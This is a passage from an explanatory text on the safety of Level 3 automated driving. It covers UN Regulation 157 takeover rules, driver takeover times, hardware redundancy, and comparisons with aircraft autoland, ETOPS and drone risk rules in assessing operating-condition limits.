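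Suppose a Level 3 car on a motorway comes to roadworks that are missing from its map. It has to recognise the cones and shifted lane markings as something it cannot handle before it can issue a takeover request. The driver then has to look up, put down the phone, and work out where the other traffic is and what the problem might be before they can steer and brake well. If the driver has fainted, the car has to stop by itself. A delay at any step uses up time that the later steps need, so engineers have to allow time for the whole sequence.

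### UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 sets approval requirements for this sequence. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without input from the driver. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to United Nations treaty records. The original version allowed the systems to operate at up to 60 km/h, and only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

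The amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), kept the road limits but raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and permitted lane changes. A system that operates above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during an emergency stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. This makes sense because a stationary car is much more dangerous in fast traffic than in a jam. A broader UN regulation on automated driving followed in June 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists it as No. 185.

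Under Regulation 157, the request before a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, must come early enough for the car to stop in time even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as bad weather or a load falling from a truck, the car must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem. The same applies to any fault that prevents the system from meeting the regulation.

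The car keeps driving during the request. It may slow down but generally may not stop unless the situation requires it. The request combines a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, and the car's own screens stop showing films or anything else unrelated to driving. Within four seconds, the request must intensify and include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel.

If the driver still does not take over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights, aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power or a braking fault, it may start the manoeuvre immediately.

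At a speed v in metres per second, a ten-second wait followed by braking at 4 m/s² gives:

distance travelled = 10 × v + v² ÷ 8

| Speed | Distance during the wait | Distance while braking | Total distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14 s |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m | 17 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19 s |

A takeover request is no use against a sudden obstacle. At 130 km/h, a car reaches an object 200 metres ahead in 5.5 seconds, about half the minimum wait. The car therefore has to brake or swerve on its own, and the regulation makes the system responsible for such emergency manoeuvres. Up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across its path in full view. But above that speed, it only has to have strategies that reduce the potential for a collision.

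The driver has to remain available throughout. The car checks that the driver is seated and belted, and it must have detected at least two signs of alertness, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, in the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it gives a warning, followed by a takeover request if the driver does not react within 15 seconds. Someone who falls asleep just after passing the check could therefore sleep for 45 seconds before the request and another ten before the car starts to stop. At 130 km/h the car would cover about two kilometres in that time with no driver able to take over. The ten seconds are a minimum, so a manufacturer could allow more.

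Another clause forbids the car to switch automatically to Level 2 lane centring when the driver takes over. A driver who does not notice the switch might keep reading in a car that now needs supervision. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) call this mismatch between the user's idea of the system and reality "mode confusion". They expect the risk to grow as manufacturers put more assistance systems in the same car.

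### Surviving the first fault

The wait for the driver changes what the hardware has to do. *Safety Design Strategies in Highly Autonomous Drive Level 2* (Stolfa, Stolfa et al., 2021) analysed four steering malfunctions, including no steering and sudden steering. Switching off the steering motor was a safe state only if the driver was attentive. Otherwise, the goal was to keep control of the car's path for up to four seconds. That is too short under Regulation 157, because a car travelling at 130 km/h may have to steer for 19 seconds before it stops.

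A Level 3 car therefore needs a backup for everything the handover depends on. Mercedes-Benz's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022) describes a car with duplicate braking, steering and power supply, including a second battery and a second steering motor. Its radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) work on different physical principles, so a condition that disables one may leave the others working. The Chinese carmaker Changan has backups for seven functions, according to People's Daily's *中国の自動運転技術の商業化応用に向けた決定的な一歩*. One is the driver interface, because a car whose display has failed cannot request a takeover without another signal.

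The backup can be less reliable than the main system because the car needs it only briefly. Suppose the main steering fails once in 100,000 hours and a simpler backup fails once in 1,000 hours. If the handover and stop take 20 seconds, then:

rate of losing both = main failure rate × backup failure rate × duration
= 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ × (20 ÷ 3,600) ≈ 6 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

This is far below the hardware target of 10⁻⁸ per hour for ASIL D. Stolfa and colleagues want to exploit this by using the stability control system to steer by braking individual wheels, since most cars already have one. They argue that duplicating every control system would make Level 3 affordable only in luxury cars.

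The calculation assumes that the backup is working when the main steering fails. If the car tests the backup only once every 30 hours of driving, a broken backup will go unnoticed for 15 hours on average. The chance that it is already broken when needed is then about 1.5 per cent, and the rate of losing both systems rises to 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, 15 times the target. Regulation 157 requires the system to check itself continuously, which avoids most of this problem. The calculation also assumes that the two systems fail independently, so a wet connector that serves both would invalidate the result.

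Stopping safely is harder than driving normally because the car has already reached its limits. *Code of Practice for the Development of Automated Driving Functions* (Cao, Griffon and colleagues, 2021) points out that some of the information the system normally uses will probably be missing by then. If road spray has covered the cameras, for example, the car may have to find the hard shoulder without them. The code says a Level 3 car's stopping strategy could be very simple, because the driver is supposed to be available, but it still recommends having one.

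### How long drivers take

Most of what engineers know about takeover times comes from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues, combined 129 studies. The mean takeover times for its 520 experimental conditions averaged about 2.7 seconds, well under ten seconds, but ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

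The meta-analysis also explains some of the differences. Drivers took over faster in urgent situations and if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and slower if they were holding a device or doing something that required their eyes. The average is therefore low partly because some participants saw an emergency ahead or had just practised. A car owner who is typing on a phone when the first request comes, after months of trouble-free driving, has not just practised and does not see an emergency ahead.

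In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long 26 drivers needed to take over when there was no emergency. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading, but the slowest times were 25.8 and 21.0 seconds. A system that allowed ten seconds, well above both medians, would have begun stopping the car before the slowest drivers took over. Some of them may have been slow only because nothing seemed urgent, and Regulation 157's escalating warnings are meant to reduce such delays.

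Average takeover times are misleading because the safety argument depends on the slowest drivers. In the meta-analysis, conditions with a longer mean also had a larger spread, so the share of very slow drivers rises quickly as the mean increases. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail on the slow side. With a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, about 0.3 per cent of drivers take longer than ten seconds. With a mean of 6 seconds and a standard deviation of 4, about 13 per cent do, which is more than 40 times as many for a doubling of the mean.

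Drivers can take over quickly but still respond badly. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds' warning of an obstacle decided faster than drivers with seven, but generally responded less well. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after resuming control before their steering became stable. Most experiments measure only the time until the driver first steers, brakes or switches off the automation, which is just the start of the recovery. Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that a slow response may come from fatigue, inattention or mode confusion. Engineers can't tell from the response time alone which of these they need to fix.

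A driver who responds too late is not necessarily hurt, because the car stops. The stop has its own risk, though:

rate of harm from stops = requests per hour × P(no response in time) × P(harm from a stop)

Suppose a car issues a request every five hours, 1 per cent of drivers don't respond in time, and one in 10,000 of the resulting stops leads to a severe injury, for example when another car hits the stationary one from behind. These stops alone would cause 2 × 10⁻⁷ severe injuries per hour, more than the 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ that human drivers cause in the BMW framework's invented example. The manufacturer can reduce the rate by issuing fewer requests, getting more drivers to respond or stopping in safer places. Regulation 157's lane-change requirement addresses where the car stops.

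### Failures without a warning

All of this depends on the machine detecting the problem. If it detects a share d of its dangerous failures in time, and a share s of the resulting requests end safely, then:

share of failures not averted = 1 − d × s

If the car detects 90 per cent of its failures and 99 per cent of takeover requests end safely, about 11 per cent of failures are not averted, giving a ninefold safety credit. Perfect drivers would raise the credit only to tenfold. If the car detected 99 per cent of its failures and 99 per cent of requests still ended safely, the credit would be fiftyfold. Beyond a certain point, better self-diagnosis improves safety much more than faster drivers do.

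High detection rates are realistic for hardware. For ASIL D, the target in ISO 26262 is that at least 99 per cent of the relevant hardware failure rate comes from faults that are either harmless by themselves or covered by a safety mechanism. Perception errors are much harder to detect, and a safety analysis cannot count the driver's availability as protection against those that trigger no takeover request.

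Even poor supervision prevents some collisions in such cases. In the Volvo experiments, where 28 per cent of the supervising drivers crashed, it reduced collisions by a factor of 3.6. A manufacturer that allows the driver to watch a film also loses that reduction. For failures without a warning, a Level 3 car's perception therefore has to be as safe as if nobody were in the driver's seat.

### Automatic landing in fog

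Published aviation rules cover a similar trade-off. Airliners can land automatically using a radio beam from the runway, and the lowest visibility in which they may do so depends on what happens when the equipment fails.

A fail-passive landing system disconnects after a fault without disturbing the aircraft's path or leaving it out of trim. The pilot then has to land manually or climb away (a go-around). A fail-operational system completes the landing with its remaining parts if a fault occurs close to the ground.

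Two numbers define the limits. The decision height is the height above the runway at which the pilot must go around unless the required lights or markings are in view. The runway visual range is the distance over which a pilot on the runway's centreline can see its markings or lights. These are the standard minima for landings with the usual radio beam in Europe, and the US limits are similar:

| Type of approach | Decision height | Minimum runway visual range |
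|---|---|---|
| Category I | 200 ft (60 m) | 550 m |
| Category II | 100 ft (30 m) | 300 m |
| Category III, fail-passive landing system | 50 ft (15 m) | 175 m |
| Category III, fail-operational landing and roll-out | None | 75 m |

The roll-out is the part of the landing after touchdown, when the aircraft still needs steering along the runway. Individual aircraft, crews and airports may have stricter limits.

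With a fail-passive system, the pilot must see at least three consecutive runway or approach lights by the decision height and keep them in view. At 50 feet the aircraft is about four seconds from touchdown, or slightly more because it levels off first. If the system disconnects then, the pilot can already see where to steer. With a fail-operational system and no decision height, the pilot does not have to see anything before touchdown. The extra redundancy replaces the pilot's view of the runway and lowers the minimum permitted visibility from 175 to 75 metres.

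Fail-operational systems also have an alert height, commonly 100 or 200 feet. If a redundant part fails above this height, the crew go around or continue under the stricter limits for the equipment that still works. Below it, they can let the aircraft land because, as with the backup steering, a second independent failure is very unlikely in the few seconds that remain.

Relying on a pilot to act within about four seconds is more reasonable in a fail-passive landing than it was for the 737 MAX, where the same assumption failed. The MAX crews faced an unfamiliar fault with conflicting warnings. In a fail-passive landing, the pilot expects a possible disconnection, has practised it in a simulator, is ready at the controls and has only two options. A Level 3 driver gets more time, but may start with no idea what is happening outside.

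Aviation also controls the surroundings more tightly. Instruments beside the runway measure visibility, so the crew don't have to judge it from the cockpit. In fog, controllers space aircraft further apart and keep vehicles away from the radio beam. An aircraft can usually climb away from a problem, whereas a car has to stop in or beside moving traffic.

### Level 3 cars on sale

Mercedes-Benz and BMW have both sold Level 3 cars, and in 2026 both dropped the option from their updated flagship saloons. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot met the international requirements in December 2021 and went on sale in Germany in May 2022, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz*. BMW had hoped to introduce Level 3 in its iX electric car in 2021, but Fortune (2021) reported that the company postponed the plan, citing safety concerns. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 reached the 7 Series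 in March 2024.

| | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Germany, parts of the United States | Germany |
| Maximum speed | 60 km/h, later 95 km/h in Germany; 40 mph (64 km/h) in the US | 60 km/h |
| Other limits | In the US, approved motorways in daylight and suitable weather | No rain, roadworks, toll plazas or temperatures below 3 °C |
| Price in Germany | From €5,950 | €6,000 at launch |

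The higher German speed came from a software update. Mercedes-Benz's *Support speed of up to 95 km/h on German motorways* (2024) says existing cars needed no new parts. California DMV (2023) described Mercedes-Benz as the first company permitted to sell or lease cars with an automated driving system to the public in the state.

The companies withdrew mainly for commercial reasons. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said that demand was too low for the system to be profitable, according to BMWBlog. Mercedes-Benz cited lukewarm demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz, and told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system in the United States was still complex and differed from state to state. In November 2026, its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded that the company had been too early, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*.

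The operating limits help explain the weak demand. A system restricted to 60 km/h is useful on a motorway mainly in traffic jams, and BMW's was unavailable in wet or cold weather. Buyers paid about 6,000 euros for a system they could seldom use. BMW's newer Level 2 system works at up to 130 km/h and costs 1,450 euros in the iX3, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*.

Level 2 systems are cheaper partly because an attentive driver makes some hardware unnecessary. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz's new Level 2 system lacks a full fail-operational design, and that upgrading it to Level 3 would mainly require redundant steering, braking and power. The cheaper systems also bring back the problems of driver supervision, at twice the speed of BMW's Level 3 system. S&P Global Mobility (2026) forecasts much faster growth for advanced Level 2 systems than for Level 3 from 2026 to 2030.

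The withdrawals are little evidence about whether drivers take over safely, since the companies did not cite failed takeovers as a reason. They also may not mean the end of Level 3. Motor1 reports that Mercedes-Benz plans to skip it and go straight to Level 4, which Burzer expects in production cars after 2030. Auto.cz disagrees, noting that Mercedes-Benz said earlier in the year that it was working on a Level 3 version for speeds up to 130 km/h. The company's head of driver assistance confirmed in June that it had not given up on Level 3, but it has announced no date.

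China is moving in the other direction. People's Daily's *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving* reports that in December 2025 the country approved its first two Level 3 models for public roads, one at up to 80 km/h in Beijing and one at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing. Private buyers could not yet buy them in early 2026. A year after those approvals, BYD obtained a permit to test Level 3 cars at up to 120 km/h, according to TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026). At that speed, a car that drives on for ten seconds before braking at 4 m/s² travels about 470 metres before it stops.

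## Limiting the operating conditions: which risks fall and which remain

The Level 3 cars from BMW and Mercedes-Benz relied on operating limits as well as their drivers. BMW's system worked only up to 60 km/h and not in rain. Engineers can claim safety credit for such limits only if they can name the dangerous conditions in advance and the car is safer inside the limits than outside them. How far both are true depends on the limit and the risk.

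### Three effects of an operating limit

An operating limit can remove conditions that trigger errors, reduce the harm an error does, or give people more time to react. These effects lower different terms in the ISO 21448 formula, and each limit leaves some risks as they were:

| Limit | Terms that fall | Risks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| No fog or heavy rain | Rate of hazardous behaviour | Faults, and errors in clear weather |
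| No roads with pedestrians | P(exposed), for pedestrians | Collisions with other vehicles |
| Low speed | P(severe) and P(not controlled) | Faults such as a failed sensor |

A lower speed can prevent a collision. Suppose a car takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². It needs about 13 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 26 metres from 50 km/h. If a child runs out 13 metres ahead, the slower car stops just in time, while the faster one hits the child at full speed because it has not started to brake. In a 2011 report for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Brian Tefft estimated that a pedestrian's average risk of death is 10 per cent for an impact at 23 mph and 50 per cent at 42 mph.

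Extra time helps only if a person or a system can use it. ISO's definition of controllability covers people's reactions, but in a driverless car the emergency braking system may use that time instead. Putze and colleagues therefore propose counting the automated system itself as a contributor to controllability.

### Excluding bad weather

Suppose that a car drives in bad weather for 5 per cent of its hours and behaves hazardously 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour in those conditions. In the other 95 per cent, the rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour. The average is:

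0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.95 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

Bad weather accounts for about 91 per cent of the hazardous behaviour. If the car never drives in bad weather, the rate of hazardous behaviour falls elevenfold, to 10⁻⁶ per hour, but one driving hour in 20 is lost.

Restricting the operating conditions earns about as much credit as having a driver. In the earlier worked example, the permitted rate was 10⁻⁵ per hour with a person who prevents 90 per cent of collisions, and 10⁻⁶ with nobody to intervene. The restricted car just meets the target with nobody to intervene, whereas the unrestricted car narrowly misses it even with that person's help. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the restricted car meets the target would still take about 3 million failure-free hours, all in fair weather.

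More generally, if the excluded conditions make up a share h of driving hours and cause a share f of the hazardous behaviour, then:

reduction factor = (1 − h) ÷ (1 − f)

With h at 5 per cent and f at 91.3 per cent, the factor is 11. A limit helps only if f is larger than h, that is, if the excluded hours are worse than average. If the car were no worse in the rain than in the dry, a ban on driving in rain would reduce the hours of service and leave the hourly rate unchanged.

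A weather limit does not prevent a brake fault on a clear day. If faults unrelated to the weather cause 4 × 10⁻⁷ hazardous behaviours per hour, they account for less than 4 per cent of the total before the limit and 40 per cent after it. Further weather limits could reduce the remaining rate by a factor of 2.5 at most, even if they removed every other error. To reduce the rate further, the manufacturer has to improve the components, add redundancy or rely on someone to intervene.

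The average rate can also be low while the rate in one condition is high. If bad weather made up only 0.1 per cent of driving, the average rate would be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, but people near the car in fog would face 200 times the fair-weather rate. According to Putze and colleagues, ISO 21448 requires both that the overall risk meet the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users.

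### Drones: fewer people below

European drone rules relate the permitted failure rate to the number of people on the ground. They apply the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) to flights that are too risky for the basic drone rules but do not need the certification used for crewed aircraft. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published the current version, SORA 2.5, in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). Finland has accepted only this version for new applications since 31 March 2026, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*.

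The target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The operator first finds a ground risk class from the drone's size, its top speed and the population density of the area it flies over. Safeguards such as a parachute can lower this class. The operator then combines the ground risk class with a class for the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft, which gives a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level (SAIL) from I to VI.

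Transpordiamet's *AltMoC Triggers for Enhanced Containment*, from the Estonian transport authority's register, gives the rule that connects these levels to failure rates. The assumed rate of losing control is 10 to the power of minus the SAIL, per flight hour. At SAIL II, for example, the drone should go out of control less than once in 100 hours. For a drone up to 3 metres across with a top speed of up to 35 m/s, flying where there are practically no crewed aircraft, the results are:

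| People per km² | Typical area | Ground risk class | SAIL | Permitted losses of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outsiders | Closed site | 1 | I | 1 in 10 hours |
| Under 5 | Forest or desert | 3 | II | 1 in 100 hours |
| Under 50 | Small farms | 4 | III | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Under 500 | Homes on large plots | 5 | IV | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| Under 5,000 | Suburbs | 6 | V | 1 in 100,000 hours |
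| Under 50,000 | City centres | 7 | VI | 1 in 1 million hours |
| Over 50,000 | Crowds | 8 | Outside SORA | – |

Moving a flight from the suburbs to farmland cuts the population density by a factor of 100 and lets the drone lose control 100 times as often. The calculation has the same form as the ISO 21448 formula:

permitted loss-of-control rate = tolerable death rate ÷ P(death given loss of control)

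EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) to Proposed MoC Light-UAS 2510-01 SAIL V and VI* calculates the permitted rate of loss of control for the two highest levels. At SAIL V, one loss of control in ten is expected to kill someone, so the permitted rate is 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.1, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. At SAIL VI, every loss of control is expected to kill someone, so the permitted rate equals the death rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. One respondent in the same document contrasts SAIL V with SAIL III, where it would take about 1,000 losses of control to cause a death.

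EASA then derives a target for individual failures by assuming that technical failures cause a tenth of all losses of control and dividing that tenth among ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. Each may occur at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour at SAIL V and 10⁻⁸ at SAIL VI. The division accounts for several failures leading to the same harm, which the ISO 21448 annex does not. EASA acknowledges that technical failures may cause a larger share in highly automated drones, but it has no data to support a different figure and keeps a tenth as a conservative assumption.

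The SAIL also determines how much evidence the operator needs. At levels I to III, the national authority may accept the designer's statement that the drone complies. Level IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, the formal approval of an aircraft design. EASA describes the SAIL as "not quantitative" because in practice it sets how strict the requirements are, much as an ASIL does. An operator at SAIL V doesn't have to fly 300,000 hours to demonstrate the permitted rate.

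Under SORA, an operational restriction, such as flying when fewer people are outdoors, lowers the ground risk class by one if it reduces the number of people at risk by about 90 per cent. Lowering the class by two requires a reduction of about 99 per cent and stronger evidence. The class stays the same if the operator merely declares that the restriction works. The operator must also use the population density of the most densely populated part of the area rather than the average density.

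The class depends on the drone's maximum possible speed, even if the operator plans to fly more slowly, because a drone that is out of control may fly faster than planned. Similarly, if one program both drives a car and enforces its speed limit, a fault in that program could remove the limit just when it is needed.

Many population maps use census data, which record where people live, so an office district or a beach can appear empty when it is full of people. EASA lets national authorities correct such maps.

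Flying over empty land does not remove the risk of hitting a crewed aircraft, so in the busiest class of airspace the SAIL is VI even if nobody is below. The target also applies per flight hour, so it does not limit the total number of deaths. Drones flying a million hours a year over one city could meet the target and still kill almost one person a year on average.

### Twin-engine airliners: distance from an airport

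An airliner with two engines can fly on one, so after an engine failure the main danger is that the other engine also fails before the aircraft can land. Limiting the distance to the nearest suitable airport shortens the time in which this can happen. In the United States, twin-engine airliners need special approval for any route with a point more than 60 minutes from such an airport, flying on one engine in still air (FAA, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)*, 2008). Approvals under this programme, known as ETOPS, began in 1985 (Federal Register, 2003).

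Under ETOPS, an aircraft with more reliable engines may fly further from an airport. Regulators measure that reliability by the rate of in-flight engine shutdowns across the world fleet of each aircraft-engine combination. For approval to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, the FAA design rule allows 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours. US regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile lower this limit to 0.02 once all operators have made the required corrections. The limit is also 0.02 for approvals up to 180 minutes, and 0.01 for longer ones.

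If the engines fail independently, the risk of losing both is easy to estimate. Either engine can fail first, and the other then has to fail during the diversion:

rate of losing both = 2 × (shutdown rate)² × diversion time

The table assumes the worst case, in which the aircraft is always as far from an airport as its approval allows. The last row uses 330 minutes, which some Boeing aircraft are approved for.

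| Diversion time | Shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Calculated rate of losing both engines |
|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| 330 minutes | 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |

Going from 120 to 180 minutes makes the diversion 50 per cent longer. An 18 per cent lower shutdown rate would be enough to keep the calculated risk constant, but the regulations require a 60 per cent reduction. The extra margin is sensible because engines do not always fail independently.

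In August 2001, for example, an Air Transat Airbus A330 ran out of fuel over the Atlantic and lost both engines. A fuel line on one engine was leaking, and the crew opened a valve that let fuel from the other side of the aircraft flow to the leak. They glided for about 19 minutes to the Azores, and all 306 people on board survived. A low shutdown rate is weak evidence that such an accident is unlikely.

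A long diversion also exposes the aircraft to other dangers, such as a fire in the cargo hold. For approvals up to 180 minutes, the US rules therefore require the fire suppression system to last for the planned diversion plus 15 minutes.

Engine shutdowns are easy to count and common enough to measure, which gives ETOPS an advantage over automated driving. The world fleet must normally accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours before approval, or about five shutdowns at a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. Five events still leave a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.006 to 0.047 per 1,000 hours, so continued monitoring matters. A carmaker trying to confirm a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour would probably see no events in the same number of hours.

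### Describing an operational design domain

Drone operators can look up population density, and airlines can calculate the flying time to an airport. Roads are harder to describe because so many conditions affect a car's safety. *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning Systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) called it an open challenge to collect the driving scenarios needed to define an operational design domain (ODD) and to measure whether they were sufficient.

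ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives engineers a standard vocabulary for operating conditions, which it sorts into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as traffic). It helps a manufacturer state an operational design domain (ODD) clearly, but it cannot guarantee that the manufacturer has thought of every condition that matters.

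A useful description of the operating conditions also states how common each one is and how well the machine must perform in it. The invented specification from Kuwajima and colleagues sets different accuracy targets for day and night. It also assumes that 40 per cent of driving takes place on fine days, 30 per cent on fine nights, 20 per cent on rainy days and 10 per cent on rainy nights. The developers then collect test data in the same proportions. They must keep checking the proportions after release, because a model tested on last year's traffic may perform worse when the traffic changes.

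*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), HORIBA MIRA's report for the UK Department for Transport, recommends defining a "target operating domain" in addition to the operational design domain (ODD). The ODD describes the conditions the designers intended, while the target operating domain specifies the routes or areas where the vehicle will run. Under this proposal, a company could not test a vehicle only in Greenwich and Coventry and then get approval for a route in Milton Keynes. The report argues that roads vary too much for "go-anywhere" approvals to be practical in the foreseeable future.

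Restricting a vehicle to a few streets that engineers have examined is a good but partial answer to the objection that no finite list of conditions can cover an open road. The engineers no longer have to list every dangerous condition in the world, but unexpected things can still happen on a familiar street. For example, a mattress can fall off a truck, or a police officer can wave traffic onto the wrong side of the road. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) still lists modelling an unpredictable physical environment among the main challenges in verifying autonomous systems.

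### Measuring how well tests cover the domain

A manufacturer can drive millions of kilometres and still miss an important condition, so it needs a way to measure coverage. The simplest method is to work through a list. Kuwajima and colleagues describe CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,469 things that can go wrong in computer vision, and suggest that manufacturers could aim to include all of them in their test data.

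Testing every combination of operating conditions soon becomes unmanageable. Ten conditions that can each take four values have 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. One remedy, called projection coverage, is to test every combination of values within each small group of conditions, such as each pair. The ten conditions have only 720 two-value combinations, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. These tests may still miss an error that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as low sun, a wet road and faded lane markings.

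Lists also give no indication of how much remains undiscovered. A statistical method published by I. J. Good in 1953, based partly on Alan Turing's wartime work, can help with this:

chance that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total observations

Suppose a test fleet records 100,000 encounters with other road users and obstacles, and 200 kinds of encounter appear exactly once. About 0.2 per cent of future encounters will then be of a kind the fleet never recorded. At one encounter a minute, that is about one such encounter every eight hours. If the car dangerously mishandles one in 1,000 of these, they alone cause 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ hazardous behaviours per hour, 120 times the permitted rate of 10⁻⁶. The estimate depends on how finely the engineers distinguish kinds of encounter, and it applies only if future driving resembles the test driving.

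ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data of Production Vehicles*). One common scenario can cause more harm than 100 rare ones, so the number of scenarios is not itself a measure of risk.

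The researchers, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, want to use data from customers' cars to measure how often scenarios occur. Their method splits each recording into simple actions, such as following a car or changing lanes, and fits a curve to each vehicle's movement. The car could then send a short description instead of all its sensor data, and engineers could use it to reconstruct the scene in a simulator. When the paper appeared, the researchers had not yet decided how to represent correlations between the parts of a scenario. As with other field data, the frequencies may not hold for an automated car, because the way it drives affects how often it encounters each scenario.

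Tests can yield more information if engineers record errors that caused no harm. HORIBA MIRA recommends that if a car fails to detect a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, engineers treat the failure like a near miss. They can then find the flaw even if no pedestrian steps into the road during testing.

### Conditions that interact

Two conditions can be much more dangerous together than either is alone. Suppose the car behaves hazardously 10⁻⁶ times per hour on dry days and 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour on dry nights or wet days. On wet nights, headlights reflecting off the road can hide the lane markings, and the rate might be 10⁻⁴ per hour. That is 25 times the 4 × 10⁻⁶ that an engineer might expect after testing rain only by day and darkness only in dry weather, and doubling the rate once for each.

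An engineer who knows about the interaction can choose a much less restrictive limit:

| Permitted conditions | Share of hours | Hazardous behaviour per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| All except wet nights | 90% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Dry days only | 40% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Excluding only wet nights achieves most of the reduction and keeps the car in service for more than twice as many hours as restricting it to dry days.

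Triggering conditions and the presence of people can also coincide more often than chance would predict. Suppose that low sun dazzles a shuttle's camera in 5 per cent of its hours and that children are near the road in 10 per cent. If the two were independent, they would coincide in 0.5 per cent of hours. But if the shuttle passes a school and the sun is low when lessons start, children might be present in half of the low-sun hours. The two would then coincide in 2.5 per cent of hours, five times as often. Reichenbächer and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to account for such dependence before they use low exposure to argue that a risk is small.

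### Limits that raise another exposure

An operating limit can increase one risk while reducing another. A system restricted to traffic jams, an example from Putze and colleagues, almost always has another vehicle just ahead.

Suppose a car in ordinary traffic closely follows another vehicle 30 per cent of the time, and failing to brake would then cause a severe injury in 10 per cent of cases. In a jam, the car is behind another vehicle all the time, but at low speed only 1 per cent of such failures cause a severe injury. Limiting operation to jams therefore reduces the chance that a braking failure causes a severe injury from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. But minor injuries could become more common. If the share of these collisions that cause any injury falls only from 30 to 20 per cent, the chance of an injury per braking failure rises from 9 to 20 per cent. The limit is still worthwhile if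 the aim is to prevent severe injuries, but the manufacturer cannot claim that it reduces every kind of harm.

Other limits have similar side effects. Keeping a car off motorways lowers its speed but sends it along streets with pedestrians, cyclists and junctions. In Germany, motorways carry nearly a third of traffic but account for about one in nine road deaths. Places with few people can also be difficult for the machine. Farrell and colleagues describe a project that uses drones to inspect mines so that people can stay out of dangerous areas. The drones have no satellite navigation underground and must fly close to walls and equipment, where a crash could at worst cause a fire or explosion.

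Limits can also move risk outside the analysis. If a driverless taxi service closes in heavy rain, some of its passengers will drive themselves. The company's crash rate improves, but whether the roads become safer depends on how safely those passengers drive compared with the taxis in the same weather.

Finally, a car with any weather limit will sometimes be on the road when conditions change. If bad weather makes up 5 per cent of hours and comes in two-hour spells, a new spell begins about once every 40 hours. A Level 3 car without a forecast would have to issue a takeover request each time. If, as assumed earlier, 1 per cent of drivers do not respond in time and one in 10,000 of the resulting stops causes a severe injury, these stops add about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour.

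Injuries from stops offset a substantial part of the benefit of excluding bad weather. If one hazardous behaviour in 100 leads to a severe injury when nobody intervenes, excluding bad weather reduces these injuries from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ per hour. Adding the injuries from stops brings the total to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, so severe injuries fall only threefold, while hazardous behaviour falls elevenfold. A good forecast would avoid some of the injuries from stops by preventing some trips from starting shortly before the weather changes.

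## Leaving the permitted conditions: detection, enforcement and fallback

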